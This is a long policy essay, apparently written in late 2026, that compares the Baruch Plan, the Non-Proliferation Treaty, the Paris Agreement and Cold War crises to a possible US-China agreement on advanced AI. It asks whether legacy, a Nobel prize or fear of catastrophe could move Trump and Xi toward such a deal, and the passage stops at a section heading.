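In December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, jointly proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up the next month. But the plan the commission then debated was entirely American. A board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first version, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946. President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present it, and Baruch rewrote it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute the rewrite partly to ego, since Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's work.

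In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and inspect and license the rest. Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors could treat any such plant in other hands as a violation without having to work out what its owner intended. Violators would face penalties fixed in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and punishments were in force.

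The order of these steps was a large part of the problem. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain, the plan started with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Washington could have learned what it wanted to know and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The plan required them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

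Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so this plan was as one-sided as Baruch's survey.

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's papers to show that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international inspection bodies in November and that Stalin approved. Molotov proposed them because the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for lacking any provision for control. Holloway doesn't take this as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin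 had launched a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

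Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The American army was demobilizing, and officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet advance in Europe. Many also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to hurry. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules.

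Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy probably could not have saved the plan. They suggest it might have succeeded under different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been at military parity. Both governments also got something out of the failure. Truman's could blame Moscow, and Stalin's could campaign for disarmament while its scientists kept working.

Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, launched in December 2024, models its ambition on the 1946 Baruch Plan. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) calls for a powerful global organization to manage the gravest risks of AI and share its benefits. Guerreschi acknowledges that the original plan failed, but he blames ordinary treaty-making. He proposes an assembly of states modeled on the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, with extra weight for the most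 powerful. He leaves out Stalin's bomb program and the lopsided order of the steps the Americans proposed, and it is hard to see how a different kind of assembly would have dealt with Stalin's program.

The same history contains a better argument for his side. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had officially adopted a plan to hand the whole technology to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe take this as evidence that after a great enough shock, proposals that would normally look naive can reach the top of a government, though they add that much of the support was shallow or cynical. Other writers on AI draw more modest lessons. *Cold War to Code War*, from the AI safety campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would all be better off for it. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed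 plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

Guerreschi also opposes leaving the treaty to the United States and China, arguing that other states would refuse to obey strict rules they did not help write. The nuclear treaty of the 1960s is a fair test of that objection.

### How two co-chairs wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

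In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, according to a U.S. State Department history, and they served as its co-chairs. For several years they made little progress on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), in a formerly confidential history, blamed much of the delay on the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear force in which West Germany would have had a share. The Soviet Union regarded the force as a hostile act, but the United States still put it ahead of the treaty in the summer of 1965.

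The two sides found a way out in the fall of 1966. The Americans were by then ready to accept wording that ruled out the Multilateral Force, as long as they didn't have to renounce it by name. Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, proposed that the treaty state only what it prohibited, not what it allowed, so that neither side had to endorse the other's alliances. By December, ACDA's director, William Foster, and the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, had drafted tentative versions of the two central articles. Countries with nuclear weapons would not hand them over or help others make them, and countries without them would not make or accept them.

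America's allies knew about the talks, but nobody had consulted them on the wording. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, attacked Foster personally and in public. To reassure West Germany, the US government wrote down its interpretation of the articles, which allowed it to keep stationing American bombs in Europe, and Foster gave Roshchin a copy. Roshchin neither accepted nor rejected it. ACDA believed that a Soviet rejection would have wrecked the treaty, so the deal depended on the Soviets' willingness to keep quiet about the American interpretation.

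The two governments didn't need to settle their other quarrels before working on the treaty. During the talks, the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American forces. ACDA found that the Vietnam War had less direct effect on the talks than one might expect, probably because nuclear weapons played no part in it.

On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs submitted their draft. Moscow had declined to present it as a joint document, so each delegation handed in its own copy, and the United Nations yearbook records the drafts as "identical but separate". The article on inspection was still missing, but President Lyndon Johnson announced in his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967) that the effort had reached its "final and most critical stage".

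Agreeing on inspection took another five months. America's European allies wanted to keep Euratom, the agency through which they inspected one another's nuclear plants. The Soviets objected that this amounted to inspection by allies and insisted on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the compromise of January 1968, a group of countries could sign a single agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA would use the group's existing records, as long as it could verify for itself that nobody was diverting material to weapons.

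The co-chairs made several concessions to the other states. They strengthened the article on peaceful nuclear energy at Mexico's suggestion, and promised to share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Italy, West Germany and Japan disliked a treaty of unlimited duration, so the final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue it. The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors, in answer to the complaint that only countries without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections.

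The United States and the Soviet Union made no concessions on the central bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They refused to let Brazil and India develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, to list any specific step toward disarmament, or to promise never to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none.

Even so, by mid-May 1968 they could count on only 60 to 80 of the 124 countries in the General Assembly. They agreed on further changes, which ACDA called "cosmetic", and lobbied hard. The Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 62 countries signed it on 1 July, the day it opened for signature.

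The United States and the Soviet Union both gained from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither gave up any warheads. The Soviet leadership most wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet negotiator, Roshchin, privately told his American counterpart, Foster, that West Germany had to join before the nuclear powers completed their own ratification. Moscow finally agreed to ratify in November 1969, four days before West Germany signed. Johnson got a major agreement in an election year and used the signing ceremony to announce talks on strategic weapons.

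The treaty has lasted. The Senate approved it in March 1969, under Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, and it took effect a year later. Nearly every country has since joined, including France and China in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never did, and North Korea, which also has them, announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Guerreschi's objection is therefore only half right. Most governments did accept strict rules written by the two superpowers, after the superpowers had spent nearly two years revising the parts they were willing to change. But several of the countries with the strongest reasons to want a bomb stayed out, and the superpowers could not make them join.

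### The climate partnership and its undoing

On climate change, the United States and China did accept limits on themselves, at least on paper. Barack Obama's administration put China at the center of its climate diplomacy from 2009, according to *Todd Stern*, the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's page for an interview with Obama's climate envoy. China was the largest emitter and had long seen climate change as a problem for rich countries to solve.

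Obama wrote to Xi to propose a joint approach, and officials worked on it quietly for nine months, according to a New York Times report summarized in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US and China Reach Climate Deal After Months of Talks* (2014). The two presidents announced the result in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China would aim to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014).

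These were separate national targets rather than one shared limit. The accompanying *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (White House, 2014) also committed the presidents to working for a global agreement with legal force in Paris the following year. IISD (2014) reported that the agreement should reflect countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities" while taking account of differing national circumstances, wording that mattered a good deal to other countries. China could keep the old principle that rich countries owe more, and the United States could argue that circumstances change as a country gets richer.

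The presidents meant the announcement to prod other governments, as Lederman (2014) reported for the Associated Press. Bob Perciasepe, the head of an American climate policy center, predicted that it would help bring them on board (*Bob Perciasepe's statement on US-China climate announcement*, 2014). It also gave Obama an answer to a standard objection at home, that American cuts were pointless while Chinese emissions kept growing. China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) finds that both countries had domestic reasons to cooperate. Inside Energy & Environment's *The Road to Paris 2015* (2014) found that every major American outlet it surveyed put the announcement at or near the top of the news, but that the emphasis in China was starkly different.

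Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Each country sets its own target under it, and the targets are not legally binding, which helped Obama to join without a Senate vote. On 3 September 2016, just before a G20 summit in Hangzhou, he and Xi together gave the UN secretary-general the documents formally joining their countries to the agreement. It could take effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. The United States and China together produced about 38%. Other countries hurried to join, and the agreement came into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption.

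Four days later Donald Trump won the presidential election. In June 2017 he announced that the United States would leave. The agreement did not allow formal notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and notice took another year to take effect, so the United States left on 4 November 2020. Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The three-year wait had already passed, so this withdrawal took effect after one year.

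The agreement survived. China stayed in, and no other government followed the United States out after 2017. Each country had its own target, so one departure didn't cancel the others' promises. A mutual halt to advanced AI would be much more fragile, because a country that kept to it alone could face the worst outcome, the zero in the payoff table above.

The Paris Agreement is the closest precedent for a joint American and Chinese initiative, but an awkward one for campaigners. Xi led it with Obama, and Trump then pulled the United States out. Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask what would bind Trump's successor, or Trump himself. A treaty with Senate consent would bind them more firmly than an executive agreement, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests, since Johnson signed it and Nixon ratified it. But Senate consent would not guarantee that the United States stayed in. George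 W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate approved it.

### From bombs and carbon to AI

Foster and Roshchin's method could work for AI. Two small teams would privately draft only the treaty's prohibitions, then negotiate the rest with everyone else. They could work through the Dialogue that Washington and Beijing set up in September if the presidents gave it a text to write. Allies would probably be as angry as Kiesinger was.

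It is harder to say what the teams could put in the text. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, compares the safety of the most advanced AI to the spread of nuclear weapons, since both governments would suffer if terrorists obtained a dangerous system or if one behaved in ways its makers never intended. That favors a narrow deal aimed mostly at third parties. But many dangerous capabilities, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, are also useful to armies and spies, and Werbach doubts that either country will give them up. He also notes that China's leading AI companies publish their models for anyone to download. A promise not to pass on dangerous capabilities would therefore restrict what those companies do now, whereas the nuclear powers of 1968 had little wish to share their weapons.

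A broad deal would require the two leading countries to restrain themselves, which was also the problem in 1946. This might be even harder now. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack, but that no similar point is in sight at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

Private companies complicate either kind of deal. Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, so a head of state who promised to stop a program could order it stopped himself. In an AI treaty, Trump and Xi would be making promises about what companies do. Obama faced a similar difficulty on climate change because the emissions came from other people's power plants and cars. He relied on regulations to cut emissions, and Trump's first administration repealed or weakened many of those regulations.

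Negotiators of an AI treaty would also have less time. The nuclear treaty took about 21 months from the breakthrough of 1966 to the first signatures, and another 20 to come into force. The basic facts about what makes a bomb hardly changed during that time. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* contrasts the Cold War's clear technical milestones with AI, which improves continuously and has no agreed finish line. A definition of dangerous AI could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

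Baruch's plan faced a similar difficulty. He told the UN commission that the line between dangerous and harmless atomic work was not "hard and fast" and would need constant review. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed drawing part of that line with "denatured" uranium and plutonium, meant to work in a power plant but not in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that no such material is technically possible.

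Negotiators of an AI treaty would also have nothing as easy to count as warheads, kilograms of plutonium or tons of carbon dioxide. Even the nuclear treaty led to arguments over definitions. Japan asked for an official American definition of a "nuclear explosive device", and Australia wanted to know what counted as "manufacture". Scott writes that artificial general intelligence has no universally agreed definition. Computing power is the obvious substitute, because inspectors can count chips. But researchers keep getting more out of each chip, as Brundage and Werner noted, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models every year.

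## Can legacy, status or a peace prize move a leader?

A president would need a strong reason to take on a negotiation this difficult. Several American writers have offered Trump his place in history as that reason, but they disagree about what he should do to earn it.

### What the writers want from Trump

In his second inaugural address, Trump said that he wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker and a unifier. Three months later, Brundage and Werner took him at his word and argued that an "AI deal" with China might define his presidency. Their proposed deal is fairly modest. The two countries would keep competing but agree on guardrails against catastrophe that each could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. The United States would also reassure China that it does not seek to undermine the Communist Party's authority.

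Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, asked for much more in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). His deal would let both countries race to build narrow systems for drug discovery or drone warfare, but would ban everyone from building superintelligence in the original sense of the word. If China broke the ban, Trump could threaten cyberattacks on its data centers. Hausenloy told Trump that no other achievement would leave a greater legacy, because Trump's earlier peace deals had affected only a few countries and this one would benefit everyone.

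The Nobel Peace Prize features most prominently in Salvador's (2026) appeal, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published it on the day Trump left Beijing. Salvador wanted workable agreements by September on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and on standards for acceptable use. These agreements would rely on technical checks rather than blind trust and would not unduly burden American companies. Salvador wrote that if Trump kept making such agreements, he would have earned the prize "for a second time". The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* also appealed to Trump, reminding him that he wrote the book on dealmaking and asking him for a strong international agreement to end the AI race.

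The writers promise Trump similar glory for very different amounts of work. A president who wanted only the credit would choose something like Salvador's narrow deal, which requires the least from the United States. Hausenloy's broad deal would do more good if he is right about the danger, but its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, and it is hard to take credit for something that didn't happen. Even Salvador's deal was more than the two governments could agree on in September, when they announced a dialogue and an incident channel but no agreement on terrorists or acceptable use.

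Trump could also seek a different legacy, as the president who won the AI race. In the order he signed on 29 September, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, he celebrates American companies for advancing the technological frontier. Two weeks earlier, according to Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If he believes he is that guardrail, he may not think he needs a treaty to be remembered for keeping AI safe.

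### Research on status and last terms

Political scientists have found good evidence that status matters to states and leaders, but most of it concerns war. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon measured each country's status by the diplomatic missions it received, giving more weight to those from high-status countries. He then compared that status with what the country's material power would predict. Countries with less status than predicted were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Those that started and won conflicts had higher status five and ten years later.

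Renshon also ran an experiment on senior political and military officials attending a course at Harvard. Those he led to fear losing status put more money into a failing investment, although feeling powerful protected some of them. A president who fears humiliation might stay in a dangerous race for the same reason, or stay too long in a failing negotiation.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018) examines how leaders differ in self-monitoring, the psychologists' term for the tendency to adjust one's behavior to make the right impression. Yarhi-Milo combined survey experiments, a statistical comparison of American presidents since 1945, and case studies of Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton. Leaders high in self-monitoring, both hawks and doves, were more willing to use force to protect a reputation for resolve. Concern for appearances can therefore change what a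 president does, but the book studies the wish to look tough and does not test whether a wish to look like a peacemaker is as powerful.

A last term seems to free leaders to do more of what they already wanted. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, but the evidence doesn't support the common assumption that presidents in their last term generally turn to their legacy and become more willing to make peace. Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi, in *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (2014), studied term limits and conflicts in 177 countries between 1816 and 2001. Democracies rarely fought one another, but those whose leaders could not run again were as prone to conflict as autocracies. Timothy Besley and Anne Case had earlier found that American governors also changed course when they could not run again, with taxes and spending rising under Democrats.

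Leaders near the end of their term have little time to complete an agreement. In late 2000 Clinton considered going to North Korea to finish a missile agreement, which would have been a considerable legacy, but he gave up the trip three weeks before leaving office because he could not complete the preparations.

None of these studies tests whether status or legacy makes a leader sign or keep a treaty. They make it plausible that Trump's or Xi's concern for his standing could affect AI policy, but they don't show in which direction.

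### What a peace prize changes

In his will, Alfred Nobel asked for the peace prize to reward work already done, but the Norwegian Nobel Committee now often honors people in the hope of helping them succeed. The Daily Beast's *Do Nobels Make a Difference?* reports the political scientist Ronald Krebs's estimate that the committee awarded 27 such "aspirational" prizes between 1971 and 2009. Nine of them aimed at political change within a country. In a 2009 article, quoted in the blog post *The Perverse Effects of the Nobel Peace Prize* (2010), Krebs concluded from case studies that six of the nine had the opposite of the intended effect and the other three had none. The prize encouraged activists, and governments became frightened and cracked down on them.

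That finding has little bearing on Trump and Xi, who are not dissidents. Prizes for peace talks are a closer comparison. Krebs notes in *Why the Nobel Peace Prize brings little peace* (The Conversation) that Yasser Arafat, Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Rabin shared the prize for an Israeli-Palestinian peace process that later collapsed. The committee also honored Colombia's president, Juan Manuel Santos, in October 2016, days after voters rejected his peace deal with the FARC rebels. Colombia's congress approved a revised deal that November, though it is hard to say how much the prize helped.

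*Does the Nobel Peace Prize Improve Women's Rights?* (Kikuta and Hanayama, 2023) compared people who happened to answer surveys just before the committee announced a winner with those who answered just after. When the winner was a women's rights activist, trust in women's organizations rose and violence against women fell, but neither change lasted.

Barack Obama's 2009 Nobel Peace Prize is the best comparison for a sitting American president. Krebs, in *Burdens of a Nobel nod*, warned that Obama might come to see the prize as a burden, because he would have to show Americans that he was not too eager to please foreigners. Nine days before accepting it, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan, and four months after accepting it, he signed the New START arms treaty. But he had begun reviewing the war and negotiating the treaty before the committee chose him, so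 these decisions don't show whether the prize influenced him.

All of this research concerns the effects of winning, but the appeals to Trump depend on the effects of hoping to win. Krebs did not study those, and they would be very hard to measure because leaders rarely admit to wanting a prize and the committee keeps its full list of nominees secret for 50 years.

Another difficulty is that the Nobel committee has a habit of awarding the peace prize before leaders have delivered, which leaves them one less reason to keep their word. It honored Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in October 1978, five months before they signed their peace treaty, though that treaty has held.

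### Trump and the Nobel committee

In May, Salvador noted that Trump was the favorite in prediction markets to win the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize. The prize went to Navi Pillay, a South African jurist and former UN human rights chief, "for her efforts to promote peace and international law", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Nobel Peace Prize*.

At a rally in Syracuse, New York, on the day of the announcement, Trump called the choice "disgraceful and embarrassing" and an "indelible stain" on Norway. He said radical ideologues had discredited the prize forever (Geo News, *Trump calls Nobel snub 'indelible stain' on Norway, says prize stands discredited*, 2026). By 20 November he sounded more resigned. He told reporters that Thailand's prime minister had written to the committee on his behalf, then said, "No Nobel Prize, but that's okay. I saved a lot of lives" (Gooding and Stanton, *Trump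 Pushes For Nobel Prize Again, Slams Iran Over 'Fake' Deal*, 2026). He announced the joint AI guardrails with Xi at the same briefing but did not connect them to the prize.

Trump clearly wants the Nobel Peace Prize, or at least resents not having it, but it is less clear whether he would change a policy to get it. The day before the 2025 announcement, he said of his peacemaking, "I didn't do it for that", according to Dawn's *White House says Trump Nobel omission was 'politics over peace'*. In January 2026, after the committee had passed him over, he wrote to Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, that he no longer felt obliged to think purely of peace. Disappointment may have weakened whatever influence the prize had on him, although he may only have been venting.

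Campaigners can't promise Trump the prize. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has told him that the committee decides independently of the government, according to ABP Live's *Trump Calls Nobel Peace Prize Choice 'Disgraceful'*. The article also reports that experts in Oslo thought his war against Iran and his designs on Greenland had hurt his chances. In explaining this year's choice, the committee warned against power politics at the expense of law, so a treaty open to every country might appeal to it more than a private bargain between the two strongest. Nominations for 2027 close on 31 January, so an agreement at the Miami summit in mid-December would be in time. The committee will announce two more prizes before Trump leaves office.

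Substitutes for the Nobel Peace Prize don't seem to give the people who offer them much influence. María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader who won the prize in 2025, delighted Trump by giving him her gold medal. Blick's *Trump furieux de ne pas avoir été choisi pour le Nobel* recounts that he later dealt with Delcy Rodríguez, who had been vice president under Machado's opponent Nicolás Maduro. Trump has also received a peace prize from FIFA, the governing body of world soccer. If he can get such honors without an AI agreement, he has less reason to make concessions for another.

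### Singapore and Hanoi

Trump's meetings with Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, show how far prestige can move a leader. In March 2018 Trump accepted Kim's invitation on the spot, before his aides had negotiated anything, and in June he became the first sitting American president to meet a North Korean leader. The Nobel Peace Prize probably did not prompt his decision, since most of the talk about his winning it came later. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, who badly wanted the talks to succeed, said at the end of April that Trump should win it. The chance to do what no president had done is a more likely motive, though Trump also had a security reason to meet Kim, since North Korea had tested missiles that could reach the United States.

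The statement the two leaders signed in Singapore on 12 June 2018 had four main points. They would establish new relations between their countries and try to build a lasting peace on the Korean Peninsula. North Korea would "work toward complete denuclearization" of the peninsula, and both sides would recover the remains of soldiers from the Korean War. Only the last point described a specific task, and North Korea handed over 55 boxes of remains that summer. The statement did not define denuclearization, set a timetable or provide for verification. Trump nevertheless wrote the next day that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat.

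Their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, failed over the missing definitions. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, his best-known nuclear complex. Trump said Kim wanted all sanctions lifted in return. North Korea's foreign minister said Kim had asked for relief from only five of the eleven UN sanctions resolutions, but those five did most of the economic damage. The Americans wanted Kim to give up other nuclear sites as well. The White House had already scheduled a signing ceremony for that day, but Trump canceled it and went home early.

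At the Hanoi summit, Trump could probably have signed a small deal with Kim Jong Un in front of the cameras, but he walked away because he thought the terms were bad. This suggests that he won't sign a deal just for the ceremony, although he may have cared less about a second summit because the first had already made history. Either way, prestige brought the two leaders together but did not narrow the gap between what each wanted.

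In June 2019 Trump met Kim again, at the border between the two Koreas, and became the first sitting US president to step into the North. They agreed to restart talks between their officials, which broke down in Stockholm in October after a single day. The summits did some good, since North Korea tested no long-range missiles until 2022 and the two countries stopped threatening each other with war, but Kim kept his weapons and built more.

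With the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, Foster and Roshchin spent months settling the central articles before the ceremony. On AI, Trump and Xi have so far followed something closer to the Singapore order, announcing "joint guardrails" before anyone has said what they are. They do have the advantage of a Dialogue in which officials could work out the terms, if the two governments use it.

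### Credit without an agreement

The host of a summit can easily give a visiting leader a good deal of prestige. After Shenzhen, Trump cited Xi's greeting him at the steps of Air Force One as proof of America's standing, and said Joe Biden had never received that honor. He rated the three-way meeting with Xi and Putin 12 out of 10, as Deschide.md's *Trump, despre trilaterala istorică de la Shenzhen* reported, although it produced no significant progress on nuclear arms, Ukraine, Iran or AI. He had given the same score to his meeting with Xi in South Korea a year earlier.

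Spectacle alone may not explain why Trump went to Shenzhen. *Trump's historic summit with Xi, Putin marks diplomatic milestone* (DiMella, 2026) quotes him as saying during the summit that the three countries were "really making history". But CBS News' *Trump holds White House news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that he later said he had not known, until reporters pointed it out, that the three leaders had never met together before. If so, the wish to be first can't have been his reason for going. The easy praise may matter more afterward, because a president who already calls the meeting a triumph is under less pressure to secure a written agreement.

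Trump has also claimed results on AI at home without imposing binding rules. He called the 308-word voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September "almost a constitution", according to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was no substitute for law.

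Renaming AI required even less. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September, and Trump signed the order a week later. The order changes what federal agencies write, but not how anyone builds or tests AI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* objected that the name leaves people's concerns about AI unaddressed. According to KJZZ, Trump told reporters in November that Xi liked the term too, which made a change in American terminology look something like a diplomatic success.

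The ambiguous name also makes it harder to tell when an agreement is only ceremonial. Television viewers would see the same handshake in Miami whether an "SI agreement" contained the ban that Hausenloy wants or only arranged for officials to exchange reports on faulty software.

Legacy should be less open to this kind of substitution than a prize, because historians can wait to see whether an agreement works. A president who thought that far ahead would have reason to prefer a treaty to an executive agreement. But a leader in office decides for himself what his legacy is. At the Syracuse rally, more than eight years after the Singapore summit, Trump listed the tensions between North and South Korea among the conflicts he said he had helped to resolve or prevent.

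## Does fear of catastrophe change what leaders do?

A leader who fears a disaster should want to reduce the danger, while one who wants credit can settle for a ceremony. Campaigners who rely on fear expect a vivid event or a briefing to make an abstract danger feel personal. The leader would then give it a higher priority, and officials would turn that concern into terms another government could accept.

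Experiments give some support to the first step. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on messages designed to frighten people. The messages modestly changed attitudes and behavior, and worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. But most of this research concerned health, and a head of state hears far more warnings than a smoker does. There is evidence about actual leaders from the Cold War, some of it in letters and diaries they wrote before anyone knew how events would turn out.

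### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy that the harder they both pulled on the rope, the tighter they would tie "the knot of war". Two days later, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy replied that they might make real progress on disarmament "as we step back from danger", and named a nuclear test ban as a priority. These letters support the first two steps of the sequence.

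Officials then worked out the terms. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken much of the day to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Both ideas predated the crisis, however. The United States had proposed faster communications between governments in April 1962, and talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, amid public alarm about radioactive fallout. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would hinder China's bomb program, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him reasons to deal with the West. The crisis probably hastened the agreement, but it didn't settle the hardest technical dispute. The Soviets offered two or three inspections a year on their territory and the Americans wanted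 at least seven, so the two sides left underground tests out of the treaty.

Later accounts also hid part of the bargain that ended the crisis. Robert Kennedy had explicitly promised that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit promise from the book. Fear made both leaders want to end the crisis, but they still had to exchange concessions to do so.

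### Reagan, a film and a war scare

Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 10 October 1983, six weeks before ABC broadcast it. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". But he concluded in the same entry that the United States needed both a deterrent, which he was already building up, and a way to make sure nuclear war never happened. On 18 November he recorded a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war. He also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to reassure them, without being soft. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech.

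Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the film, the briefing and a war scare that November together changed Reagan's policy. The war scare is the most doubtful of these causes. A NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons from 7 to 11 November, and some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert. A secret American review in 1990 judged the danger very serious, but the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never came close to war. In any case, Reagan's diary entry of 18 November doesn't mention the exercise, and the fullest intelligence reports on Soviet fears came after his January speech.

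Reagan did not send the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the president's arms control efforts. Meyer has called that popular story a myth.

Reagan's tone may also have changed for other reasons. He had proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, his staff had been preparing a new approach to Moscow during 1983, and he faced re-election in 1984. He also thought his military build-up now allowed him to negotiate from strength. Whatever his reasons, he had nobody to make a deal with. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in West Germany. The two countries did not sign the treaty scrapping their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers until December 1987, after the Soviet leadership had changed twice.

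### Gorbachev and Chernobyl

Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for a year when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. On 14 May he said on television that the accident showed what an abyss nuclear war would open, and he extended a Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Twenty years later he wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse.

Chernobyl seems to have strengthened a policy Gorbachev already had. Before the accident, he had halted nuclear testing in August 1985 and proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. Notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev also record an economic motive. In October 1986, Gorbachev told officials that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Chernobyl may have done more to make Soviet leaders accept foreign inspectors, since secrecy had made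 the accident worse, but that effect is harder to document.

An essay in The Cipher Brief likens Trump and Xi to Reagan and Gorbachev, who nearly agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. It argues that Trump and Xi could strike a deal to avoid "CyberMAD", an AI version of mutually assured destruction. Reykjavik is an awkward model because the leaders' shared fear of nuclear war led them to incompatible demands. Reagan's horror of nuclear war was one reason he refused to give up his plan for a missile shield in space, and Gorbachev would not disarm unless work on the shield stayed in the laboratory.

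### The Pope's appeal

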